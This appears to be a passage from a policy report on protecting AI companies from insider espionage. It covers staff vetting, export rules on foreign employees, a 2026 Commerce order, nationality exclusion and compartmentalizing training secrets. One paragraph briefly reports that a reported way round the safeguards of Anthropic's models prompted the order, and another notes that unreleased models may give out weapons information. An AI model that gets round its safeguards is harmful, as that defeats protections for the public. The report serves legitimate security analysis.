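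Investigators then collect records and may interview employers, neighbours, friends and relatives, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, written by a former CIA and National Security Agency executive. The writer's own clearance took about six months. CIA applicants also take a polygraph test, whose accuracy scientists dispute.

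An official called an adjudicator reads the results and decides. Since 2017 adjudicators across the government have used the same thirteen guidelines, in a directive known as SEAD-4. The guidelines cover:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference;
- personal conduct, criminal conduct and sexual behaviour;
- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions;
- handling of protected information, use of information technology, and outside activities.

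Each guideline lists facts that raise concern and facts that reduce it. Large unpaid debts count against an applicant, for example, but they count less if the cause was illness or redundancy and the applicant is paying them off. The adjudicator weighs the person's life as a whole and must refuse if a real doubt remains. Only a few guidelines deal directly with loyalty. Most cover weaknesses that somebody else could exploit, or signs that a person is careless with rules.

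Until recently, the government reinvestigated people with top-secret clearances every five years and those with secret clearances every ten. Continuous vetting has largely replaced these reinvestigations. Computers check criminal, terrorism, financial and public records for as long as a person holds a clearance, and send an alert when something changes. An analyst confirms that the alert concerns the right person and decides whether it matters.

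Little public evidence shows how well continuous vetting works. Contractors have pressed the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most US background investigations, for figures on it. Jamison (2026) reported in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that the agency was still gathering information on how alerts are handled and resolved. Judging the program would require knowing how many alerts uncovered a real problem and how long the person kept access in the meantime, not just the number of alerts.

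### How long clearances take

More than four million people hold US clearances, a Government Accountability Office (GAO) official told Congress in early 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*. An initial top-secret clearance took an average of 206 days in early 2025, excluding the slowest tenth of cases, according to the GAO. The goal was 114 days. For contractors' staff, the average in the last three months of 2025 was 227 days for a top-secret clearance and 156 days for a secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026).

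Investigation often takes less time than adjudication. ClearanceJobs reported that in a quarter when the total for contractors was 243 days, opening the case took 20 days, investigating it 97 and adjudicating it 126. By March 2026 the average top-secret investigation took 57 days, again excluding the slowest tenth, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official as saying that AI is cutting background checks from "months to hours" by making "little tiny decisions" before a human looks at the case. If adjudication still takes four months, faster record checks will save less time than the official's claim suggests.

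These figures are all approximate. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, lists five ways of timing the process, each covering a different part of it, and found that officials had changed one quarter's secret-level average from 104 days to 92 without mentioning it. The GAO has reported that several intelligence organisations recorded their processing times inaccurately and calculated them in different ways. An AI company can still plan on roughly seven months.

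Seven months is a long time to keep a new researcher away from the work. Governments handle the delay by granting interim access before investigators finish, but this can go wrong. Homeland Security News Wire cites a report that Natalie Harp, an aide to President Trump, spent over a year in her White House job before she went through the usual checks. The Trump administration had limited interim clearances to six months. Companies competing for the same few researchers would be similarly tempted to let temporary access continue for too long.

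### Vetting that rises with access

Background screening first appears at ISL3 in RAND's measures for protecting algorithmic insights, the level meant to defend against criminal gangs and ordinary insiders. It applies to roles such as insight-heavy research and security, and companies can buy it from commercial providers. At ISL4, staff with access to the most sensitive insights must disclose every relationship that could create a conflict of interest or a risk of coercion. People in powerful roles must also rotate and take holidays, so that whoever takes over their work may notice anything odd. At ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit certain insights to people cleared by a single country, or checked to an equivalent standard.

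The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, has drafted a more detailed scheme for companies that want to withstand attacks by the strongest states. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the group notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would have a company assign every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), depending on its access to the most capable models and to critical security systems. Everybody would complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's, and the company would check the answers against sources it can lawfully use.

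| Level | Further vetting | What staff must accept |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary company access) | Periodic criminal record checks | Secrecy agreement and notice of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Periodic criminal record checks | As SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees | Advance notice of travel; two people to approve critical actions |
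| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | Interviews, and the most intensive monitoring | Special handling rules; restrictions after leaving |

A company would screen people again every 18 months at SenL-1, with the interval shortening to 13 months at SenL-5, and also when they changed jobs or monitoring turned up something worrying. This is far more frequent than the government's old five-year cycle. But Linwei Ding's uploads from Google took less than 12 months, so even at the highest level, a company could have screened him just before he began and not again until he had finished.

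The Private SF-86 creates a security risk by collecting researchers' debts, foreign relatives and personal troubles in one place. A spy who obtained the files could use them to decide whom to approach and how. In 2015 the government discovered that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management and taken background files on more than 20 million people. Thiergart and colleagues propose applying the form to all staff, which would add files on people with access to little worth stealing. A shorter form for the lower levels would make more sense.

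The draft calls private vetting "inherently limited" and leaves open whether any company can do it well enough without government help. Even for SenL-5, a company could use only sources that a private business can lawfully consult, which excludes intelligence files. The draft also does not settle how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard.

### Three employees at one company

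Suppose an AI company hires a recruiter, a researcher who will use an unreleased model, and an engineer who can move the weights.

The recruiter can read CVs and internal job descriptions but cannot access the models. Under Just Security's scheme, the company would confirm the recruiter's citizenship or immigration status, check the sanctions lists and do no further checks. Under the SL5 Task Force's scheme, the recruiter would probably be at SenL-1, so they would also complete the Private SF-86 and be screened again after 18 months. Both schemes grade people mainly by what they can do to a model, which may understate the risk of this job. A recruiter knows who works on what, who is unhappy and who is looking for more money. A foreign intelligence service would find that information useful even though it contains no technical secrets.

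Just Security suggests reviewing the researcher's substantive contacts. An analyst would compare the researcher's travel, co-authors, investments and outside posts with the answers on the form, then ask about any gaps. The researcher would probably be at SenL-3 or SenL-4. Both levels require staff to report foreign contacts, and SenL-4 also requires notice of trips. RAND's researchers would ask for more if the work also revealed how the company trains its models. A company that graded staff only by their access to models would overlook that knowledge and put this researcher at too low a level.

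The engineer would undergo everything above, plus interviews with people who know them. Just Security recommends judging such people on factors adapted from SEAD-4, including foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, and vetting them continuously afterwards. At SenL-5 the engineer could enter the most secure areas unescorted, but only with a second SenL-5 colleague present, so Thiergart and colleagues do not rely on vetting alone even for the people vetted most closely.

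A company would have to decide in advance what to do when a check finds a problem. Refusing access to an engineer with large gambling debts protects the weights, but if every admission ends a career, the next engineer will hide the problem. The company could instead move the engineer to other work while they pay off the debts, and review the case in six months. To get honest answers, it needs to promise something like this before it hands out the vetting form.

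### Government help under NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, alongside shared threat intelligence and joint security exercises, but agencies do not have to offer vetting.

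The 120-day deadline passed on 3 October 2026. That doesn't show that any AI researcher has gone through a government check, because the clause doesn't require agencies to publish their agreements or report how many people they have vetted. Congress has considered similar ideas. According to ClearanceJobs, an intelligence bill listed clearance adjudications and insider-threat measures among the ways to protect advanced AI.

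A government agency could help by checking names against intelligence files, sponsoring clearances for some staff, or simply teaching companies what to look for. Just Security suggests that agencies keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation on access. Companies would then benefit from files they cannot see, and the arrangement would avoid the problem that candidates in California may ask to see a report.

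But the company could not check the recommendation, and an employee wrongly flagged by an agency might lose their job without learning why. The government normally gives people it refuses a clearance written reasons and a chance to appeal. A vetting partnership should offer similar rights, particularly because so many staff in this field have family abroad.

### When spies turn

These checks are most useful if people who later spy already look different from other applicants. The best public evidence on this comes from Katherine Herbig's studies, done for the Defense Department, of Americans who spied. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), which covers 1947 to 2007, reported that 37 per cent of those who began spying after 1990 held no security clearance, so most of the rest had passed government vetting.

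Vetting may still be useful. People without clearances rarely reach secrets that a foreign state wants, so cleared people would make up most of the list even if the checks worked well. Nobody can count the spies the checks turned away, or those who never applied because they expected to fail.

The dates when cleared people began spying are better evidence about checks at hiring. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976, first approached Soviet intelligence in 1979, and spied on and off until his arrest in 2001. Even a perfect investigation at hiring would have found no espionage in either man's past, or in Ding's.

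Cuban intelligence, however, recruited Ana Montes before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She passed its vetting and spied for 16 years. Hiring checks can therefore miss even planted agents, the people they are best suited to catch, although her case doesn't show how often that happens.

Supporters of continuous vetting can reasonably argue that it could catch people who turn long after they are hired. Ames was in debt when he first sold secrets, and later paid cash for a house costing more than half a million dollars on a government salary. Automated financial checks would have had a fair chance of flagging the debt or the purchase. They might also deter somebody in his position.

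Somebody would then have had to act on the alert. A colleague of Ames raised concerns about his spending in 1989, but Ames was not arrested until 1994. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, himself an FBI agent, told a superior that he suspected Hanssen of spying, and the bureau did not pursue it. Both agencies already had the kind of warning that continuous vetting is supposed to produce, so the contractors' request for data on how DCSA resolves alerts matters more than any promise of faster record checks.

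Money is also a poorer signal than these two cases suggest. Herbig found that 80 per cent of the Americans who began spying after 1990 received no payment, and that divided loyalties had become a more common motive. Some of the unpaid spies may have been arrested before anyone paid them, but a credit check won't reveal someone who spies for a cause or for a relative. Well-paid AI researchers may also have fewer debts to exploit than the soldiers and civil servants in Herbig's data. Ding's opportunity was a chance to run his own company, which would have appeared in a business register or on a conference programme, if anywhere. AI companies would probably learn more from repeatedly searching public sources for employees' outside ventures than from copying the government's credit alerts.

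Helping staff in trouble may do more than either, though the evidence for it is mostly indirect. The federal guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on cites evidence that disgruntlement and conflict with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. A manager who notices and helps could remove the grievance before a recruiter learns of it. But people must believe that asking for help is safe. RAND's guidance for clearance applicants and holders has separate sections on concerns and misperceptions about mental health treatment, finances and relationships. Applicants who expect to be rejected for a truthful answer have good reason to keep quiet. A company could reduce this fear by separating the people who offer support from those who decide on access, with a narrow exception for immediate danger.

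Support and continuous vetting both normally end when the person leaves. Jerry Chun Shing Lee left the CIA in 2007. Three years later, at a meeting in Shenzhen, Chinese intelligence officers offered him $100,000 and promised to look after him for life in return for what he knew. In 2019 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to spy for China. A researcher who leaves an AI company also takes knowledge with them. RAND's researchers recommend that companies remind departing staff of their obligations, and Thiergart and colleagues propose further restrictions on people leaving SenL-5 jobs. Even with these measures, a company would learn of an approach years later only if the former employee chose to report it, so it should give former staff someone to call.

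## Limits on access by nationality

Citizenship is a blunt way to screen staff. An employer can check it in minutes without an investigator, but it excludes people for something most of them did not choose. US law already restricts some foreign employees' access to technology through the deemed-export rule, and for 18 days in June 2026 the government applied a much broader limit to one AI company.

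### The deemed-export rule

The Commerce Department enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control civilian goods and know-how that could also have military uses. A company can break these rules without sending anything abroad. If an engineer shows a foreign colleague a controlled design, explains it aloud or shares the source code, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country. Chipmakers, aerospace firms and universities have worked under this rule for decades.

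The deemed-export rule is based on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer born in China who has become Canadian is treated as Canadian. The stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology, take into account every citizenship a person has ever held. Neither applies to permanent residents of the United States, so the deemed-export rule would not have restricted Linwei Ding at Google or Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI.

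The rule also covers just part of an AI company's knowledge, because it applies only to technology that needs a licence for the person's country and exempts published research. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended controls to the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule formally rescinding it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Even the Diffusion Rule would mostly not have covered training techniques that researchers explained to each other.

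A model can, however, produce controlled information that nobody at the company possesses. Just Security argues that a model's answers can sometimes count as controlled technology, depending on what the user asks. Staff often work with unreleased versions that are more capable than the public ones and refuse fewer requests. A foreign employee who tests whether such a model will help build a biological weapon might receive an answer that the company would have needed a licence to share with them.

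### How a technology control plan works

Firms in other industries use technology control plans to employ foreign staff lawfully. A plan sets out written procedures for who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation in these plans. Most firms can log who opened which file, but an AI company would also have to log staff prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs, because the outputs may contain controlled information that was never in any file.

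Under a plan of the kind Just Security recommends, an employer would first separate the small amount of work that could reveal controlled technology from everything else, and only then consider nationality. Three equally qualified researchers would be treated roughly as follows.

| Work | US citizen or permanent resident | National of a partner country | Chinese national on a work visa |
|---|---|---|---|
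| Ordinary engineering with released models | Access | Access | Access |
| Using unreleased models | Access after a check of foreign contacts, with logging | The same | The same |
| Work that reveals controlled civilian technology | No licence needed | A licence exception often applies | Individual licence, and no access until it arrives |
| Tests designed to draw out weapons information | No licence needed | Usually needs government approval | Excluded, because US policy is to refuse a licence for military technology |

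Each licence application covers one person and includes a CV, which officials check for signs that the technology might be passed on. They can approve the application on condition that the company follows its control plan. The wait is a drawback in such a fast-moving field, because a researcher delayed for several months may miss a whole project.

The last row of the table goes further than the law requires. A company cannot always tell in advance whether a model's answer will count as civilian or military technology, so the safe course is to exclude Chinese nationals from the whole test. The exclusion is still narrow, because they could use the same model for other work, including most research on how to train it.

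### The June 2026 order

According to Just Security, The Information reported that government officials had considered a broader exclusion before June, which would have barred foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June.

Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order explicitly covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

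The US government issued the order because of a warning about the models' safeguards, not because of foreign staff. Amazon had told officials about a way to get round the safeguards, and the administration said Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic disputed that the flaw was serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the technique it had reviewed found a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. The company called the order a misunderstanding and said it would comply.

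An employer already holds its staff's immigration documents, so it could sort staff by nationality within a day. Anthropic had no such records for its customers and could not identify the foreign ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its foreign employees lost access as well. If any of them had been working on the safeguards that worried the government, the order stopped them from testing a fix on those models.

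On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, along with a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original order, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, "including deemed export", according to the letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

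Lawyers doubted that the order was lawful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also told companies that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

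One of the two provisions Lutnick cited deals with military intelligence services in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. A Harvard Law Review blog essay pointed out that the order nevertheless applied to all foreigners. A Canadian or British researcher at Anthropic therefore lost access as well.

### Measures since June

The withdrawal settled the matter only for those two models, and the department could send a similar letter about the next model. No later public measure sets rules for foreign staff at AI companies, although several nearly do.

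In June the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee urged the Energy Secretary to restrict Chinese nationals at the government's national laboratories, which recorded more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 financial year. They have also introduced a bill, the GATE Act, to limit such access to government laboratories, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). In August Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced four bills on Chinese technology and espionage. According to Siasat's *US senators target China tech loopholes*, they cover an annual report on China's AI, a longer period for prosecuting export offences, foreign-owned affiliates, and hiring at the Commerce Department. The department's November rule on chips restricts companies based on where they are headquartered, regardless of their staff's nationality.

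A partnership under NSPM-11 could help companies vet foreign employees, but the memorandum does not specify who may have access to what. So an AI company that wants to know whether a Chinese researcher may use its next model has only the old deemed-export rule, a withdrawn letter and its lawyers' uncertain advice to guide it.

### The case for exclusion

Supporters of exclusion argue that a foreign state has a hold over its citizens that no interview can remove. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which Cotton and Lee cite in their letter, requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. A researcher who does not want to help could still be pressured through parents in Wuhan. In 2024 a security analyst told the Financial Times that "simply maintaining ties to certain countries" could leave a person open to exploitation, as Saxena reported for Asia Financial.

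China puts pressure on families. In 2017 people working for its government flew an elderly man from China to New Jersey to persuade his son, a former official wanted on corruption charges, to go home. A Brooklyn jury convicted three men over the scheme in 2023. But that case concerned a fugitive, and there is far less public evidence of China using families to extract commercial secrets.

Some statistics also support limits by nationality. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours more immigration, counted 1,485 people identified as having spied in the United States between 1990 and 2019, including commercial spies. Of these, 890 were foreign-born. A foreign-born resident had about a 1 in 2.2 million chance of being identified as a spy each year, compared with 1 in 13.1 million for someone born in the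 country.

Nowrasteh had no obvious motive to exaggerate the sixfold difference. But "foreign-born" includes naturalised citizens and permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule does not cover. The count also includes people who smuggled goods and never worked inside a company with secrets. If investigators looked harder at immigrants, that would also have raised the number of spies they found among them.

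Exclusion is also attractive because vetting abroad is hard. An American investigator cannot interview neighbours in Shenzhen or trust a police record from there. When one mistake would do very great harm, refusing access to people you cannot check is the safest response. This is the best argument for the single-country clearance rule that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list at ISL5, which would allow "no routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign-national staff".

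RAND's measure would be much stricter than the deemed-export rule. US clearances go to citizens, so permanent residents would normally need an equivalent check. A British researcher with a British clearance would also be outside the system. But the measure covers specific insights at the highest level, not a whole research department, and RAND does not say that any company should adopt it.

Officials have not publicly made that larger demand. After Alfozan's arrest, Jay Clayton, who leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were both "realities". He cited the OpenAI case as evidence of how far people would go to overtake America's lead, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, but did not say that a state was behind it.

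### How many researchers a ban would affect

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security. That group includes many naturalised citizens, and Americans who took a degree abroad.

Another widely used source, MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, classifies researchers by where they took their first degree. Just Security cites it for the claim that 38 per cent of those who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had studied in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. The 38 per cent may be a mislabelled figure from MacroPolo's edition for NeurIPS 2022. In that edition, 38 per cent of leading researchers at American institutions had first degrees from China and 37 per cent had them from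 the United States. It put the worldwide share with Chinese first degrees at 47 per cent.

Neither source counts foreign persons in the legal sense. Someone who graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2008 may have been an American citizen for years. AI companies do not publish the nationalities of their staff, so outsiders cannot say whether a citizens-only rule would remove a tenth of a company's researchers or half of them. The figures still make it very likely that the loss would be large and that Chinese nationals would make up much of it.

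### Judging contacts and conduct

The alternative is to ask directly about the risks that nationality is supposed to indicate. If the worry is family pressure, an American citizen whose parents live in Shanghai is as exposed as a Chinese citizen whose parents live there, and more exposed than a Chinese citizen whose parents moved to Vancouver. If the worry is a job offer from a Chinese start-up, nationality is a weak predictor of who will accept one. The "substantive contacts" test in ITAR rests on the same reasoning, and under the section that contains it, nationality alone does not bar access.

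Many American insiders, including Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen, Ana Montes and Ahmad Abouammo of Twitter, were citizens, so a citizenship rule would not have excluded them. These cases do not show that citizens are as risky as foreigners, because most of the jobs were open only to citizens. Katherine Herbig's study of American spies has the same limitation, since it includes nobody whom a citizenship rule would have excluded. The cases do show that agencies that exclude nearly all foreigners still need every other protection.

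The contacts test has a serious weakness because a planted agent would hide their contacts, and a company has few ways to check a denial. Private screening firms fill some of this gap. Saxena reported that Strider Technologies flags people for a closer look using data on how foreign agencies recruit, such as through the Chinese "talent plans" that offer researchers generous pay. Such tools find public ties more easily than secret ones, so they will tend to flag innocent people who are open about their ties along with careless spies.

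Excluding foreigners can also keep out people who would help to catch spies. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for a Chinese-born engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk in Nanjing in 2017 and then asked him for the company's engine designs. Supporters of exclusion would expect the ministry to target someone of Chinese origin. But when the FBI confronted the engineer, he agreed to cooperate and helped to lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him. A US court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison.

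For nearly all jobs at an AI company, the contacts test seems the better rule. It covers citizens and permanent residents, including the accused in both recent AI cases, and lets most foreign staff keep working. Limiting access to one country's cleared staff is easier to defend for a few insights that a company would protect at ISL5 anyway, provided it tells people before they join which work will be closed to them.

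### The China Initiative

The United States has recently treated links to China as grounds for suspicion. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and related offences. It soon extended to academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or positions from the agencies that paid for their research.

The department never published a full list of cases, so MIT Technology Review compiled one. In December 2021 it counted 77 cases and about 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. Some of the convictions were for serious thefts. Xiaorong You, a chemist and naturalised US citizen, was sentenced to 14 years in prison for stealing formulas for the coatings inside drinks cans.

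Several of the China Initiative's cases against academics collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a Canadian citizen at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021 after a jury had failed to agree. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, a naturalised American at MIT, in January 2022. A jury did convict Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist born in the United States, of lying about his ties to a Chinese university. The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said he had found no cases driven by bias but that the programme's name had encouraged a harmful perception of bias.

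The low conviction rate does not prove that the other defendants were innocent. Many were in China, where American courts could not reach them, and others were still waiting for trial when MIT Technology Review made its count. The Initiative was also a prosecution programme, so an AI company cannot use its results to estimate how many spies a nationality rule would stop. The results do show how easily a policy about a foreign government can turn into suspicion of an ethnic group, since neither Chen nor Hu was a Chinese citizen when the FBI arrested them.

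Surveys suggest that many scientists felt this. In 2021 Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li surveyed nearly 2,000 scientists at 83 American universities. Of those of Chinese descent, 42 per cent felt that the US government had racially profiled them, against 9 per cent of the others. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues reported that, of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars helped to recruit respondents for the second survey, so the most worried scientists may be overrepresented. Many of those who had thought about leaving may also never do so.

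Xie and colleagues used the addresses on published papers to track scientists of Chinese descent, and found that departures from the United States rose by 75 per cent after the China Initiative began. About two-thirds of those who left went to China. The timing suggests that the Initiative contributed, but the pandemic, new visa restrictions and rising Chinese research budgets came in the same years and may also have contributed. Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found that ethnically Chinese students became 16 per cent less likely to start a doctorate in the United States between 2016 and 2019. That drop began before the Initiative did, so general tension between the two countries must explain part of it.

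Leading AI researchers seem to have been less willing to leave. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 top researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, and in 2025 found 87 of them still at American institutions. This is some reassurance for companies that have tightened their screening, but it is weak evidence of what would happen under an outright ban, since these researchers stayed in a country that still let them do the work.

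### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, an aeronautical engineer, is the best-known scientist whom the United States drove away. He arrived from China in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and worked on secret American rocket projects during the Second World War. He applied for US citizenship in 1949. In June 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied.

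Qian then decided to go back to China, and the US government stopped him. Officials seized his papers, detained him for about two weeks and then kept him in the country for five years so that his secret knowledge would go out of date. He sailed in 1955, while American diplomats were negotiating with China over the release of US prisoners. In China he led the missile programme from its beginnings, and by 1966 the country had launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary who had tried to keep Qian in the United States, called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

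Kimball's verdict assumes that Qian would otherwise have stayed. His citizenship application suggests he would have, but other Chinese scientists went home voluntarily after the 1949 revolution. China also had Soviet missiles to copy and would probably have built its own without him, though more slowly. Officials in 1950 had some reason to be nervous, since Chinese troops were fighting Americans in Korea by the end of that year. The formal reason for withdrawing his clearance was his alleged politics, not his nationality. Iris Chang's biography, *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995), found no conclusive evidence that he had ever been a Communist Party member.

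The five-year delay may well have made Qian's particular secrets outdated, but it did not reduce his ability to organise engineers and solve new problems, which was what China needed. AI secrets become outdated even faster than rocket designs did, while research skill probably lasts just as long as it did then. An AI company also has no power to keep someone in the country, so a researcher it suddenly locks out because of their passport could be working for a competitor in Beijing within weeks.

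## Dividing knowledge so that no one person holds it all

Vetting and nationality limits control who gets access. Compartmentalization still offers some protection after a company has trusted the wrong person, even if the company doesn't know who that is.

Robert Hanssen's spying at the FBI shows how a widely searchable store of secrets can help an insider. The bureau's computerised case system let him open files that had nothing to do with his job. He also searched it for his own name to find out whether he was under investigation.

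### One question at five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND would prefer to keep algorithmic insights in one guarded place, as companies can with model weights. But staff need the insights to do their work, so the researchers settle for reducing how much each person and each computer holds. They let the company decide how to divide the insights. It might separate model architecture from training data, or general improvements from those that could make a model dangerous.

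They illustrate the levels with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that needs far less computing power than competitors use. Dr Chen, who works on the data team, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data, so her team can decide what to collect next. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1 the company encrypts and logs the messages, but any employee can still open the recipe, and so can anyone who steals an employee's password.

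Need-to-know begins at ISL2 as a habit. Dr Chen's manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data and leaves out the recipe. No technical control prevents the team head from sending everything. Even so, this step probably brings the most benefit for the effort of any on the scale, since it takes only one conversation and Dr Chen still gets what she needs.

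At ISL3 the company writes the compartments down. Each has a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents (ALPINE for the training team, SUMMIT for the data team), a list of people allowed in, and its own nondisclosure agreement. Software enforces the list. A researcher in ALPINE writes Dr Chen's summary and the compartment's owner approves it. A monitoring system records the transfer and raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before. An insider who tried to collect material from several compartments would leave a trail of such requests.

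ISL4 adds encryption, with separate keys for each compartment, so a hacker who controlled every SUMMIT server still could not read ALPINE's files. Two people in ALPINE must now approve the summary, and the operating system tags any document Dr Chen makes from the summary and blocks copying to unapproved places. The company also marks each copy so that it can trace a leak, as in a canary trap.

At ISL5, staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one compartment, in separate buildings, and may have to wait through a cooling-off period before transferring. Dr Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE, so her question to that team goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content. Two researchers prepare the answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people bring it to her on a storage device. A foreign state that wanted both teams' secrets would have to recruit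 somebody in each.

### A recipe split three ways

An example with invented numbers shows what a company gains by dividing knowledge. Suppose a training recipe combines three improvements. Better data cuts the cost of training by a factor of 1.5, a new architecture by a factor of 2, and a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) by another factor of 1.5. If the effects multiply, the whole recipe cuts the cost by a factor of 4.5. Each improvement has a team of 20, five research leads combine the results, and one employee in 500 is a spy.

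| | Open sharing | Three compartments |
|---|---|---|
| People who could leak the whole recipe | 65 | 5 |
| People who could leak the architecture | 65 | 25 |
| Saving that a spy in the data team could pass on | 4.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Chance that a spy holds the whole recipe | 12% | 1% |

If one person in 500 is a spy, the chance that a group of *n* people includes at least one is 1 − (499/500)ⁿ, which is 12 per cent for 65 people and 1 per cent for five. Dividing the 65 people into compartments doesn't change the 12 per cent chance, but it reduces how much a spy among them is likely to get.

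The 1 per cent is too optimistic, because it holds only if spies are scattered at random. A foreign intelligence service that knew about the compartments would concentrate on the five leads. Hanssen and Aldrich Ames both worked in counterintelligence, where their jobs required them to look across many secret operations. A company that divides its knowledge needs to vet the few people who still see all of it far more carefully than everybody else.

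More than five people may need that view. Engineers who launch the full training run need the parts to work together, and someone has to find out why a run failed. RAND's researchers suggest software that assembles sensitive components only while a job is running and then removes them, so that fewer people open the complete set. System administrators are another problem because they can often read files they have no reason to understand. Edward Snowden was an administrator working for a contractor when he copied a huge number of secret files from the National Security Agency. After he gave them to journalists in 2013, the agency's director told Congress that it would introduce a two-person rule for administrators.

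Two-person access means that neither person can open or copy the protected material alone. Dario Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic already had a two-key system for its model weights in 2023. The rule works against a lone thief if the second person checks what the first is doing and doesn't approve requests out of habit. It fails if the two work together, and it cannot stop either from remembering what they have legitimately read.

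Some secrets can't be split. The three-part recipe can be divided because each part is useful alone, but that also means a spy on the data team gets something valuable. An idea as compact as the attention mechanism has no parts to divide among teams, so a company can only limit how many people know it.

### What AI companies do now

Anthropic was using compartments by 2023. Amodei said on the podcast that the company restricted knowledge of each "compute multiplier" (an architectural innovation that makes training more efficient) to the people who needed it. Very few people could leak all of them, though more could leak one. He said that a 1,000-person company where everybody knew every secret was guaranteed to have both a leaker and a spy.

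Informal channels can undo this division. Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, said in late October 2026 that it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records. If the start-up's account is right, any staff member with access to those channels could have learned the same details without hacking.

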